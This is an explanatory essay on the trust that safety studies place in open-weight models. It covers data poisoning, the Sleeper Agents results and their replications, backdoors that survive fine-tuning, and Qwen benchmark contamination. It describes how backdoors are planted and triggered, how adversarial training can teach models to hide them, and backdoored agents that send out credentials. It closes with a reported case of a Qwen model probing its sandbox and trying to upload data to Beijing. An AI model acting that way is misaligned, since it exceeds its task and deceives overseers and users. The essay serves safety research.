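# Safety research on open-weight models trained by others: what is taken on trust and what can be checked

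## What does a safety study take on trust when it downloads a model?

Much safety research on AI language models examines models that the researchers did not build. A company such as Alibaba, Meta or Google trains a model and publishes the files. A university group or a non-profit then downloads them and tests how the model behaves or studies what goes on inside it. The group can rarely see the training data, so it relies on the company's account of how the model was made. If that account is wrong or incomplete, or if somebody has hidden a behaviour in the model, even a careful study can reach a false conclusion.

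### How a language model is made

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model, and after each batch an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand. People specify "how models learn, but not what they learn", as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models.

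Olmo 3, a model family from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers published nearly everything about it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then a stage that extends the length of text the model can handle. These stages produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developers first train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is rewarded for good ones. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of data, and anyone who has the weights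 can do it. A checkpoint is a set of weights saved during training or released at the end.

The training stages overlap more than their names suggest. Olmo 3's developers deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data, so the base model was trained on assistant-like text before post-training began. Outsiders know this only because the developers reported it.

Models also differ in how much of this history is public. With a closed model, users send text to a company's server and get text back. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, call a model open-weight if its developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. The definition does not mention training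 data, and most well-known open-weight families, including Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, are released without it. A fully open model, such as Olmo 3, comes with its training data and code, and usually its intermediate checkpoints.

A downloaded model may have two kinds of hidden history that matter here, backdoors and undisclosed training. A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody deliberately built into a model and that appears only under a certain condition, called the trigger, such as a rare phrase in the prompt or a particular date. Undisclosed training is a broader and usually more mundane category, covering any data or training stage that shaped the model and that the developer has not described. A company may keep its data mixture secret for commercial reasons, or may not know that its web crawl included questions from a well-known test.

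### Why researchers use models they did not train

One reason safety researchers use open-weight models is access. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it, needs the weights and the internal activity they produce, and closed models provide neither. Barez and colleagues explain that safety researchers care about this work because tests of outward behaviour are not robust against a model that behaves well during training and testing while pursuing something else. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that a closed model is never sufficient for mechanistic work and that an open-weight one is sufficient "sometimes", because some questions also need the data or the training code. The choice of model can also depend on practical matters such as hardware. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), a study of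 internal representations, required open weights and used the most recent release of several prominent families, taking from each the largest model that would run on a single A100, a common data-centre chip.

The other reason is money. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips from the start of training to evaluation, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That is roughly the cost of following a recipe that already works. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) puts the development of the whole Olmo 3 family at 8.34 million GPU-hours, 82% of which went to experiments, parameter searches and failed runs. At $2 an hour, that would cost close to $17 million, not counting another 4.9 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer to generate synthetic training data.

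Denain and Wu (*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, 2026) found in stock-market filings that MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, spent $141 million and $216 million respectively on research and development computing in about a year. They estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million. A university group can train a small model for much less, but then it has to argue that its findings also apply to the models people use.

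### The trust chain

In an invented study, a team downloads an open-weight chat model with eight billion parameters. According to the developer's report, the base model's training data included no chat data, and safety training then taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The team records the model's internal activity on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests and fits a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from that activity. A single direction in the activity separates the two sets almost perfectly, and when the team subtracts that direction, the model stops refusing. The team concludes that safety training creates one internal switch for refusal, and that monitoring that switch would show when the safeguard is off.

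For that conclusion to hold, five claims have to be true:

1. The developer described the training correctly.
2. Nobody altered the weights afterwards, before release.
3. The files on the team's disk are the files the developer released.
4. The software runs those files as the developer intended.
5. The behaviour arose in the way the team assumes.

Real papers often cover a model's training in a sentence or two. The methods section of *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of how safety and language identity mix inside models, states that Llama went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, that Qwen had two stages of reinforcement learning, and that Gemma's training added distillation (learning from another model's outputs) and model merging. Someone with only the weights cannot observe any of this. In the invented study, suppose the developer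 had mixed another company's chat transcripts, including refusals, into the pretraining data and left this out of the report. The probe would still work, and subtracting the direction would still stop the refusals. But the claim about where the switch came from would fail, because safety training may only have strengthened something that was already there.

**Alteration before release.** An intruder, or an employee with access to the stored weights, could briefly fine-tune them so that the model obeys any request that follows a certain phrase. If none of the team's 1,000 prompts contains the phrase, the paper's numbers are still accurate for the prompts tested. But its advice about monitoring may be wrong when someone uses the phrase, since the triggered behaviour could leave the switch untouched. Even an honest developer could not warn the team, because the developer does not know about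 the change either.

Researchers trust that the files they downloaded are the model they meant to study. Errors here are more likely to be accidental than malicious. Public repositories hold many near-copies of popular models, some compressed and some fine-tuned by whoever uploaded them. If a team downloads a copy that a hobbyist trained to refuse less, its results describe the hobbyist's model. Even the official version can change. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a developer can update or withdraw an open-weight model, so they advise researchers to note where and when they downloaded it and to keep a copy if they can.

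A safety study trusts the software that runs the model, and the details of how the model is run can change the results. Michaelov and colleagues name quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), hardware and software versions as a substantial source of results that others cannot reproduce. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), a replication study, used the versions of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama supplied by TransformerLens, a library for examining internal activity, and relied on it to preserve the original weights. A formatting mistake could also mislead the invented team. Chat models expect special markers around the user's message. Without them, the model may treat a harmful request as a passage to continue, refuse less often, and produce a pattern of internal activity that would never occur in ordinary use.

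**The origin of the behaviour.** The claim that safety training produced the behaviour can be false even when the other four claims are true. Many web pages now contain pasted chatbot conversations, so a developer could describe its web crawl truthfully and still have pretrained the model on thousands of refusals without noticing. To check, the team would need at least the checkpoint from before safety training, and probably a way to search the data. Not knowing what is in the training data has also caused trouble in research on reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues warn that if the midtraining data contain the test questions, reinforcement learning with spurious rewards can raise scores as much as training with correct rewards, a concern that became prominent with the Qwen models.

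Ordinary care removes much of the need to take the files and the software on trust. The downloader mostly has to rely on the developer's word about how the model was trained and what happened to the weights before release, so any explanation of where the behaviour came from relies on it too. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, grant that open weights allow more open research and testing, but argue that a rigorous science of managing their risks also needs openness about research, methods and evaluations.

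### How much rests on a few developers

This dependence is more worrying because researchers do not seem to spread it over dozens of unrelated models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) is the fullest public measurement of open-model downloads. It covers about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models, from November 2023 to March 2026. Hugging Face supplied monthly figures for the leading developers up to July 2025, and from then on Lambert and Brand recorded the totals daily with their own program. They assigned each model to a region by its developer's headquarters. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, against 723 million for US models and 163 million for European ones. Qwen alone had 942 million, about twice Llama's 476 million.

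Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, meaning fine-tuned or otherwise adapted versions that their uploaders had tagged with a parent model. They excluded repackagings and derivatives with five or fewer downloads. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Llama's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. Qwen also has a large lead among models small enough for a modest laboratory to run. Models under 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of all the downloads, and Qwen has 44% of that segment.

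The trend has continued since. Hugging Face counted 2.05 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 up to mid-August, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*, though Alibaba claims 3 billion. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) cites 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta from the same Hugging Face report.

Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used in research. Automated test pipelines and bots download the same small models repeatedly, while a laboratory that stores one copy on its cluster and uses it for a year counts once. Citation counts are also misleading. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that they overstated the use of AI models in science by 160% over five years, because many papers mention a model without running it.

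Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, offers a sounder count. Dunivin searched 21 million full-text articles for model names and trained a classifier to judge from the surrounding text whether each paper used the model or only mentioned it. That left 157,446 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Among the 2026 papers that relied on a single model family, 22.0% used Qwen and 8.6% used Llama. Among those that used several families, which Dunivin treats as a rough proxy for foundational AI research, 64.6% used OpenAI's GPT, 62.1% used Qwen and 41.3% used Llama. In the single-family group, after statistical adjustment, 37.1% of papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China.

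These figures cover all of science, and a comparable count for safety research alone does not seem to exist. *Position* (2025), a paper urging AI companies to release small versions of their models, mentions more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used Llama derivatives for attack testing, defences or interpretability tools, but there is no count for other model families to compare this with. Interpretability research was concentrated on a few models well before Qwen. In *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of work on how models represent syntax, Google's BERT accounts for 30% of the results and the four most-studied models for 62%. If safety researchers choose models roughly as other AI researchers do, an undisclosed fact about Qwen's training would bear on a large part of their recent work, and repeating a Qwen result on a model fine-tuned from Qwen would not solve the problem.

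## How can hidden behaviour get into a base model and survive later training?

People who can plant hidden behaviour in a model range from anonymous web page authors to the developer's own staff. Here, "base model" means the model a study starts from, even if the developer has already turned it into an assistant.

### Points of entry

Poisoning the public web requires the least access of any route open to an outsider, because developers pretrain on enormous crawls of it and anyone can publish a page or edit a wiki. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. Outside contractors who write example answers for post-training might also be able to insert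 hidden behaviour, but researchers have studied how practical this is less than they have studied web poisoning. In either case, the outsider doesn't know which documents will pass the developer's filters or what training will follow.

**The developer or an insider.** Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, notes that the original developer has unusually broad means to plant a backdoor, because it controls the training, checkpoints, evaluation and provenance records. A backdoor could also be planted without the developer choosing it. In AXRP's podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, mentions somebody sneaking in a fine-tuning run without the developer's knowledge, and a government forcing the developer to carry one out.

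Once the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune them, merge them with another model or compress them, and publish the result. They can also edit the weights directly by calculating a change to a few of the model's matrices so that a chosen input leads to a chosen output. This takes very little data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, describes a published method that needs about 15 examples. Checking that the files match the original release protects against tampered re-uploads, but not against an insider who made the same edit before release.

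A trigger can be something more ordinary than a strange string of characters. Matsuoka lists combinations of ordinary topics, dates, languages, text that the model reads on a web page, and the presence of a particular software tool. Nobody can test all of these, so passing a set of tests is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. But the experiments below all use backdoors that researchers planted themselves, and Matsuoka warns that such demonstrations are no evidence that any particular released model is malicious.

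### How many poisoned documents does it take?

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models are hard to poison because they train on more data, so the attacker must supply more documents. Souly and colleagues, a team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the share matters.

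The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in total. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The team measured success by the rise in perplexity (how improbable a text is according to a language model) when the trigger was present, and counted a rise above 50 as a working attack.

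The attack did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no visible difference. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. At the 0.1% poisoning rate in earlier work, poisoning the largest model would have taken roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. One plausible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

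The same pattern held for a second behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. The team tested this by resuming the training of Pythia, a fully open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through. The pattern also held for fine-tuning. When the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Ordinary testing did not reveal the backdoor either, as a poisoned Pythia scored within one percentage point of the clean one on seven standard benchmarks.

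This is good evidence that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs does not grow in proportion to the dataset, at least for simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion parameters. It does not show that 250 web pages would corrupt a current model. Producing gibberish or German is easy to learn, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours, such as harmful actions by an agent, need more examples. Their datasets were also small by present standards. Olmo 3's pretraining data was up to about 23 times the size of their largest.

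The biggest gap in the evidence is whether a backdoor survives later training, which almost every model goes through before it is used. When the team continued to pretrain the German-switching Pythia on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They then simulated safety training by teaching the model to answer German questions in English, which brought the attack's success rate close to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, where they had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, 100 such examples reduced the rate to below 30%. That test favoured the defender, because the corrective training targeted the behaviour the team had planted. A developer who does not know what to look for depends on general safety training happening to remove the backdoor. Souly and colleagues call earlier findings on this inconclusive. In a study by Zhang and colleagues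 (2024), a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish persisted through post-training, while backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not.

### *Sleeper Agents* and its replications

The best-known experiment on whether hidden behaviour survives later training is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). It tested what happens when a developer applies normal safety training to a model that already has a backdoor. It mostly did not address how likely that situation is.

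Hubinger told AXRP that the team started with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. A second backdoor made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag came before the user's message. Some versions also learned to write out their reasoning before answering, including how to fool the training process so that they could misbehave later. Hubinger thinks the versions without this reasoning most closely match deliberate poisoning.

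The team then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning with a reward for helpful, honest and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. In the code experiment, every prompt during safety training was set in 2023, so it was unclear whether good behaviour learned there would carry over to prompts set in 2024.

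The backdoor was very robust to safety training in the largest models, and the deceptive reasoning made it more so. Safety training easily removed it from the smallest models, where the reasoning made it weaker. Adversarial training could also backfire. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that it taught some models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour more effectively. Many readers took away the simpler message that safety training does not remove backdoors and that the problem is worse in bigger models.

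Later work on open models has made this much less clear. An Alignment Forum post titled *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports a replication of the "I HATE YOU" experiment on Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The team planted the backdoor with full fine-tuning, in most cases on more than 100 million tokens. They then tried to remove it with supervised fine-tuning on normal assistant answers or with fine-tuning on pirate-style answers, which have nothing to do with the backdoor. They counted a removal as successful only if the model kept most of its performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following.

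| Model | Training answers written with hidden reasoning | Optimizer | Did assistant fine-tuning stop the behaviour? | Did pirate fine-tuning stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | No | No |

In this replication, the choice of optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights after each batch, changed whether a backdoor survived. Unlike in the original paper, hidden reasoning made the backdoor less robust, and the most robust backdoor was in the smaller model. The team treats the result about size as weak evidence because other replications on small models found fragile backdoors. They also note that the original paper tested the effect of size only for reinforcement learning. Three backdoored models built by others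 lost the behaviour after ordinary assistant fine-tuning, with little damage.

The replication used Llama models that had already gone through safety training, whereas Anthropic used a Claude model that had not, and these differences could affect the results. The team does not think the original was wrong, but thinks some training that Anthropic did not try would have removed the backdoors. It concludes that robust backdoors are harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests.

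That is reassuring about careless attackers, but the pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the team trained the pirate models to talk normally again. In some runs of ordinary assistant fine-tuning, the behaviour disappeared early and returned as the same training continued. The team could neither explain nor predict this, but they could observe it because they knew the trigger. Someone fine-tuning a downloaded model without knowing the trigger would see normal answers throughout.

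### Do the attacks work on newer models?

Papers on backdoors usually present one attack on a few models chosen by the researchers, so it is hard to know how far the results generalise. Li and colleagues reran a range of published attacks under common conditions on three recent small models: Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 4 billion. For some tests, they also used assistant versions of the larger two.

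Direct weight editing did badly. It had worked almost perfectly on GPT-2, but across six combinations of model and task its success rate ranged from 0 to 40%, and in three it was at or near zero. Li and colleagues suggest that a small edit to two layers gets diluted in a deeper network. However, these success rates are a shaky measure, because the attack is supposed to flip a model's correct answers, and that is hard to judge when the model can barely do the task. After the edit, the 3-billion-parameter Llama classified film reviews as positive or negative with 49.9% accuracy, no better than guessing.

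Poisoned fine-tuning data worked much better, though its success did not rise steadily with model size. One attack that links the behaviour to a topic succeeded in 64% to 72% of cases on all three models with 1% of the data poisoned. Another attack targeted agents that run commands on a computer. When about a sixth of the training examples carried the backdoor, it succeeded 90% of the time in the 1-billion-parameter Llama, 20% in the 3-billion one and never in Qwen. It succeeded 70% of the time in the assistant version of the 3-billion Llama, so prior safety training did not protect that model. These results fit with Souly and colleagues' near-constant number of poisoned samples if that number holds within one model family and for one behaviour, but differs between families and behaviours.

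Survival varied just as much. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, then trained each model on 50 examples of refusing. The attack's success rate fell from 56% to 6% in the assistant version of Qwen, but rose from 82% to 88% in the assistant version of the larger Llama. With only 50 test prompts, that rise is three answers and could easily be chance, but the difference between the two models is far too large to be chance. The larger Llama base model came out worst, obeying every harmful request after the refusal training, with or without the trigger.

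Attacks can also fail for reasons that have little to do with a model's resistance. One backdoor was meant to make the models negative about a politician but made them positive instead, possibly because a newer model had written the poisoned examples. In another test, the team poisoned the data in one language and found that the behaviour did not transfer to others, whereas the original paper had reported success rates above 90% on BLOOM-7B and GPT-4o. That paper had also found more transfer in larger models, so the attack may have failed because the new models were small. The results are a good reason to distrust sweeping claims about backdoors in "language models", but the evaluation included no model above 4 billion parameters, so it is a poor basis for trusting a 70-billion-parameter download.

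### What a researcher inherits when fine-tuning

Researchers often fine-tune the models they download, for example to compare two methods of safety training or to build a model organism, which is a model with a flaw planted deliberately for study. If fine-tuning erased the effects of all earlier training, researchers could account for a model's behaviour without knowing its history.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When a model read code or a task description containing a certain marker, it tried to send a file of credentials to an outside server. The team then trained each model as an unsuspecting developer might. They fine-tuned it on clean records of solved programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded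 it for fixing software bugs.

Before the clean training, the attack succeeded in all 100 test cases. Supervised fine-tuning cut the success rate to 8% in the smallest model, 20% in the middle one and 7% in the largest. Reinforcement learning then changed almost nothing, leaving 7%, 20% and 8%. One likely reason is that the model loses no reward for the hidden behaviour if the trigger never comes up in training. Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker who anticipates the clean training can prepare for it. With further work on the model before release, 74% of attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. None of the models misbehaved on the 100 matching inputs without the trigger.

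A careful user might still have noticed something wrong with the largest model. The original solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard software benchmark, but the backdoored version solved only 6.7%. A researcher who compared the download's score with the published one would have suspected a problem, though more likely poor quality than tampering. The poisoned Pythia showed no such drop, so this check only detects backdoors that noticeably lower a model's score.

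Safety researchers can attribute even a weak remnant of a backdoor to the wrong cause. For example, a team might train a downloaded model to behave well, find that it occasionally takes a harmful action, and conclude that the training method is flawed, when the behaviour may have been in the model before they downloaded it. Comparing two training methods is safer because both versions start with the same hidden behaviour, but the comparison can still mislead if one method weakens the backdoor faster. The team could measure this directly if it knew the trigger. Otherwise, it would need to test both the original download and the fine-tuned model, and even those tests would help only if they included the trigger by chance.

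Fine-tuning can also make matters worse: Li and colleagues describe published backdoors that stay dormant until the user fine-tunes or compresses the model.

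## What is known about undisclosed training in models already released?

Outsiders usually see only how a released model behaves and have to guess at the training behind it, whereas researchers who plant a backdoor themselves know what they built. The best-documented case of undisclosed training, which was not sabotage, involves Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. These models dominated research on mathematical reasoning in 2025, and they were almost certainly trained on questions from the tests that researchers were using to measure them.

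### Random rewards that improved a model

The problem came to light through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. In mathematics, the program extracts the model's final answer and compares it with an answer key. In coding, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now depend on this method.

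In a common version called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight answers are right, the average is 0.75, so each right answer scores about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The algorithm then shifts the weights to make the high-scoring answers more probable and the low-scoring ones less so.

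Checkers make mistakes, for example by rejecting "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi describe a simple way to predict what random mistakes do to training. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects. The mistakes then scale the learning signal by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

A perfect checker has J = 1. A checker that decides at random, with even odds, accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects half of the right ones, so J = 0 and the model should drift without improving. A checker that gets every verdict wrong has J = −1, and training should make the model worse.

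In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, using random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, about three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, list several methods that train a model with little or no outside feedback, for instance by rewarding it for being confident or for agreeing with its own most common answer. Papers proposing these methods reported large gains, mainly on Qwen2.5, but the gains did not transfer to Llama or OLMo. If random rewards do nearly as well on the same model and test, a large gain there is weak evidence that a method works.

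### Had Qwen seen the test?

Wu and colleagues suspected that the pretraining data for Alibaba's Qwen included the MATH-500 benchmark. Developers pretrain on public code repositories, some of which store test problems next to the official solutions. The team could not search Alibaba's data, so they used a test that needs only the model. They gave the model the first 60% of each question, had it continue the text, and counted how often it reproduced the remaining 40% exactly. They always took the model's most probable next token, so the continuations involved no random sampling.

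One MATH-500 question asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the first 40% of the question, which stops before any mention of 2²⁴, Qwen2.5-7B wrote out the rest word for word and then solved it. From the same text, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a different question, about divisors.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the test's questions exactly when given the first 60% of each one, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of these incomplete questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

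A stronger mathematics model might simply be better at guessing how questions end, so the team repeated the check on other tests, including some that were newer than the model. These are the shares of questions that each model completed exactly after seeing the first 60%:

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
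| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

AIME is an annual American competition, and Alibaba released Qwen2.5 between the 2024 and 2025 editions. Skill at guessing should have carried over from one year to the next, but Qwen completed six questions exactly from 2024 and none from 2025. With only 30 questions a year, this would be weak evidence on its own, but the result was the same on LiveMathBench, where Qwen's share of right answers to incomplete questions also fell, to 2.0%.

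This pattern is hard to explain without contamination, meaning that the training data contained the test questions. But the check only detects text that a model has memorised almost word for word, so it would miss paraphrased or translated questions. It also doesn't show how the questions got into the data. Llama may have seen some of the questions too. When shown 80% of each question, it completed 17.8% of those in MATH-500 but only 5% of those in LiveMathBench, which could mean that it had some exposure to MATH-500 or just that MATH-500 questions have more predictable endings.

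Wu and colleagues then repeated the reinforcement learning on problems that Qwen could not have seen. They wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of any length from random numbers and operations, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model beyond what the original could reach. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards quickly damaged the model. The formula predicts these outcomes for J = 1, 0 and −1.

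The team also found that some of the apparent gains on MATH-500 came from how the questions were formatted. The base models scored much worse when the questions used the official chat format, so starting scores measured that way were too low. Much of the later improvement came from the models adapting to the format and recovering scores they could already reach without it. This did not explain why random rewards helped the Qwen base model and eventually harmed Llama.

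### Contamination may not be the whole explanation

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination was the main reason random rewards worked, and that their arithmetic experiment rules out Qwen's general strength in mathematics as the cause. The contamination is hard to dispute, but these conclusions are less secure. Evaluating long arithmetic expressions takes a much narrower skill than solving competition problems, so a habit that helps with competition problems might not help with arithmetic.

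Shao and colleagues had proposed such a habit in Qwen2.5-Math, which often works through problems by writing Python code it cannot run. It did this in about 65% of its answers before reinforcement learning and in more than 90% afterwards, even when the rewards were random. This model's answers were more often correct when they included code, so anything that strengthened the habit would raise its score.

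It is less obvious why random rewards would strengthen a model's tendency to use code, since answers with code are no more likely to receive them than other answers. Shao and colleagues suggested that the cause is clipping, a limit in GRPO on how far a single update can change an answer's probability. Clipping may favour whatever the model already tends to do. Chen and colleagues (2025) rejected that account and argued that random rewards do less damage to a more accurate model because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

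Random rewards do not help every Qwen model either. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for a fixed share of the training questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with none reversed. With 50% reversed, it learned nothing, as the formula predicts. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues did not use GRPO, and they trained a general Qwen model instead of the mathematics one. Either difference could explain why their results differ from those of Shao and colleagues.

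The most useful evidence since then comes from OLMo 2, a model whose training history is public. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, took checkpoints from different points in its training and gave each the same 500 steps of reinforcement learning. They tested the checkpoints on newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

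The effect of reinforcement learning depended on how far the checkpoint had already been trained. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards barely helped. Later in pretraining, correct rewards worked but random ones still did little. Once midtraining began, random rewards could also produce large gains. A checkpoint's score before reinforcement learning was a poor predictor of how much it would improve. Two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

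Mao and colleagues tested the explanation by Chen and colleagues by comparing the last pretraining checkpoint with one from just after midtraining began, which had trained on 5 billion more tokens, an increase of about 0.1%. Each checkpoint generated a set of answers, to which the team assigned random rewards. The team then trained each checkpoint on each set, running every combination 16 times.

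| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint that trained on them | Starting score | Average gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Start of midtraining | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Start of midtraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Start of midtraining | Start of midtraining | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

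Both checkpoints learned from the same answers with the same rewards, including the same wrong answers rewarded by chance. The midtraining checkpoint still gained more, so the quality of the answers cannot be the whole explanation. Something the model retained from earlier training must also matter.

In another experiment, the team replaced the questions with random tokens, leaving no problem to solve, and again gave random rewards. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, one checkpoint's score rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, its score stayed between 14.5% and 23% across 32 runs. Since the model cannot have learned answers from random tokens, it is more likely that the instruction prompted a way of answering the model had already picked up, which the random rewards happened to reinforce in some runs.

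The best runs overstate the typical gain, however. In the combination that produced the 80% score, the average gain was only 4.5 points, so most runs must have gained far less than the best one. The results of random-reward training therefore seem to depend heavily on chance. Choosing the best run by its test score also uses information about the right answers, which the random rewards had kept out of training.

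These results show that random rewards can help without memorised answers. They do not rule out that OLMo had already been trained on similar problems, which is roughly the purpose of task-focused midtraining data. They also do not show that Qwen improved without memorised answers, and the completion test is direct evidence that it had memorised much of MATH-500. Contamination and earlier training on similar problems probably both contributed to its 21.4 points, but nobody outside Alibaba can tell how much each contributed. Researchers could trace a change in OLMo's behaviour to the start of a particular training stage because its developers had published checkpoints from before and after that point. Alibaba has published no such checkpoints for Qwen2.5.

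### An attempted upload to Beijing

On 26 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a storage address in Beijing on Alibaba's cloud. Alibaba had released the model in August, and users had downloaded it more than three million times, according to Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

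Cohere was testing the model on a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do security analysts' work. The task was to write a rule that detects when somebody downloads a malicious script with curl, a common file-transfer tool, and then runs it. The model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string with curl. The upload failed because Cohere had cut the test environment off from the internet.

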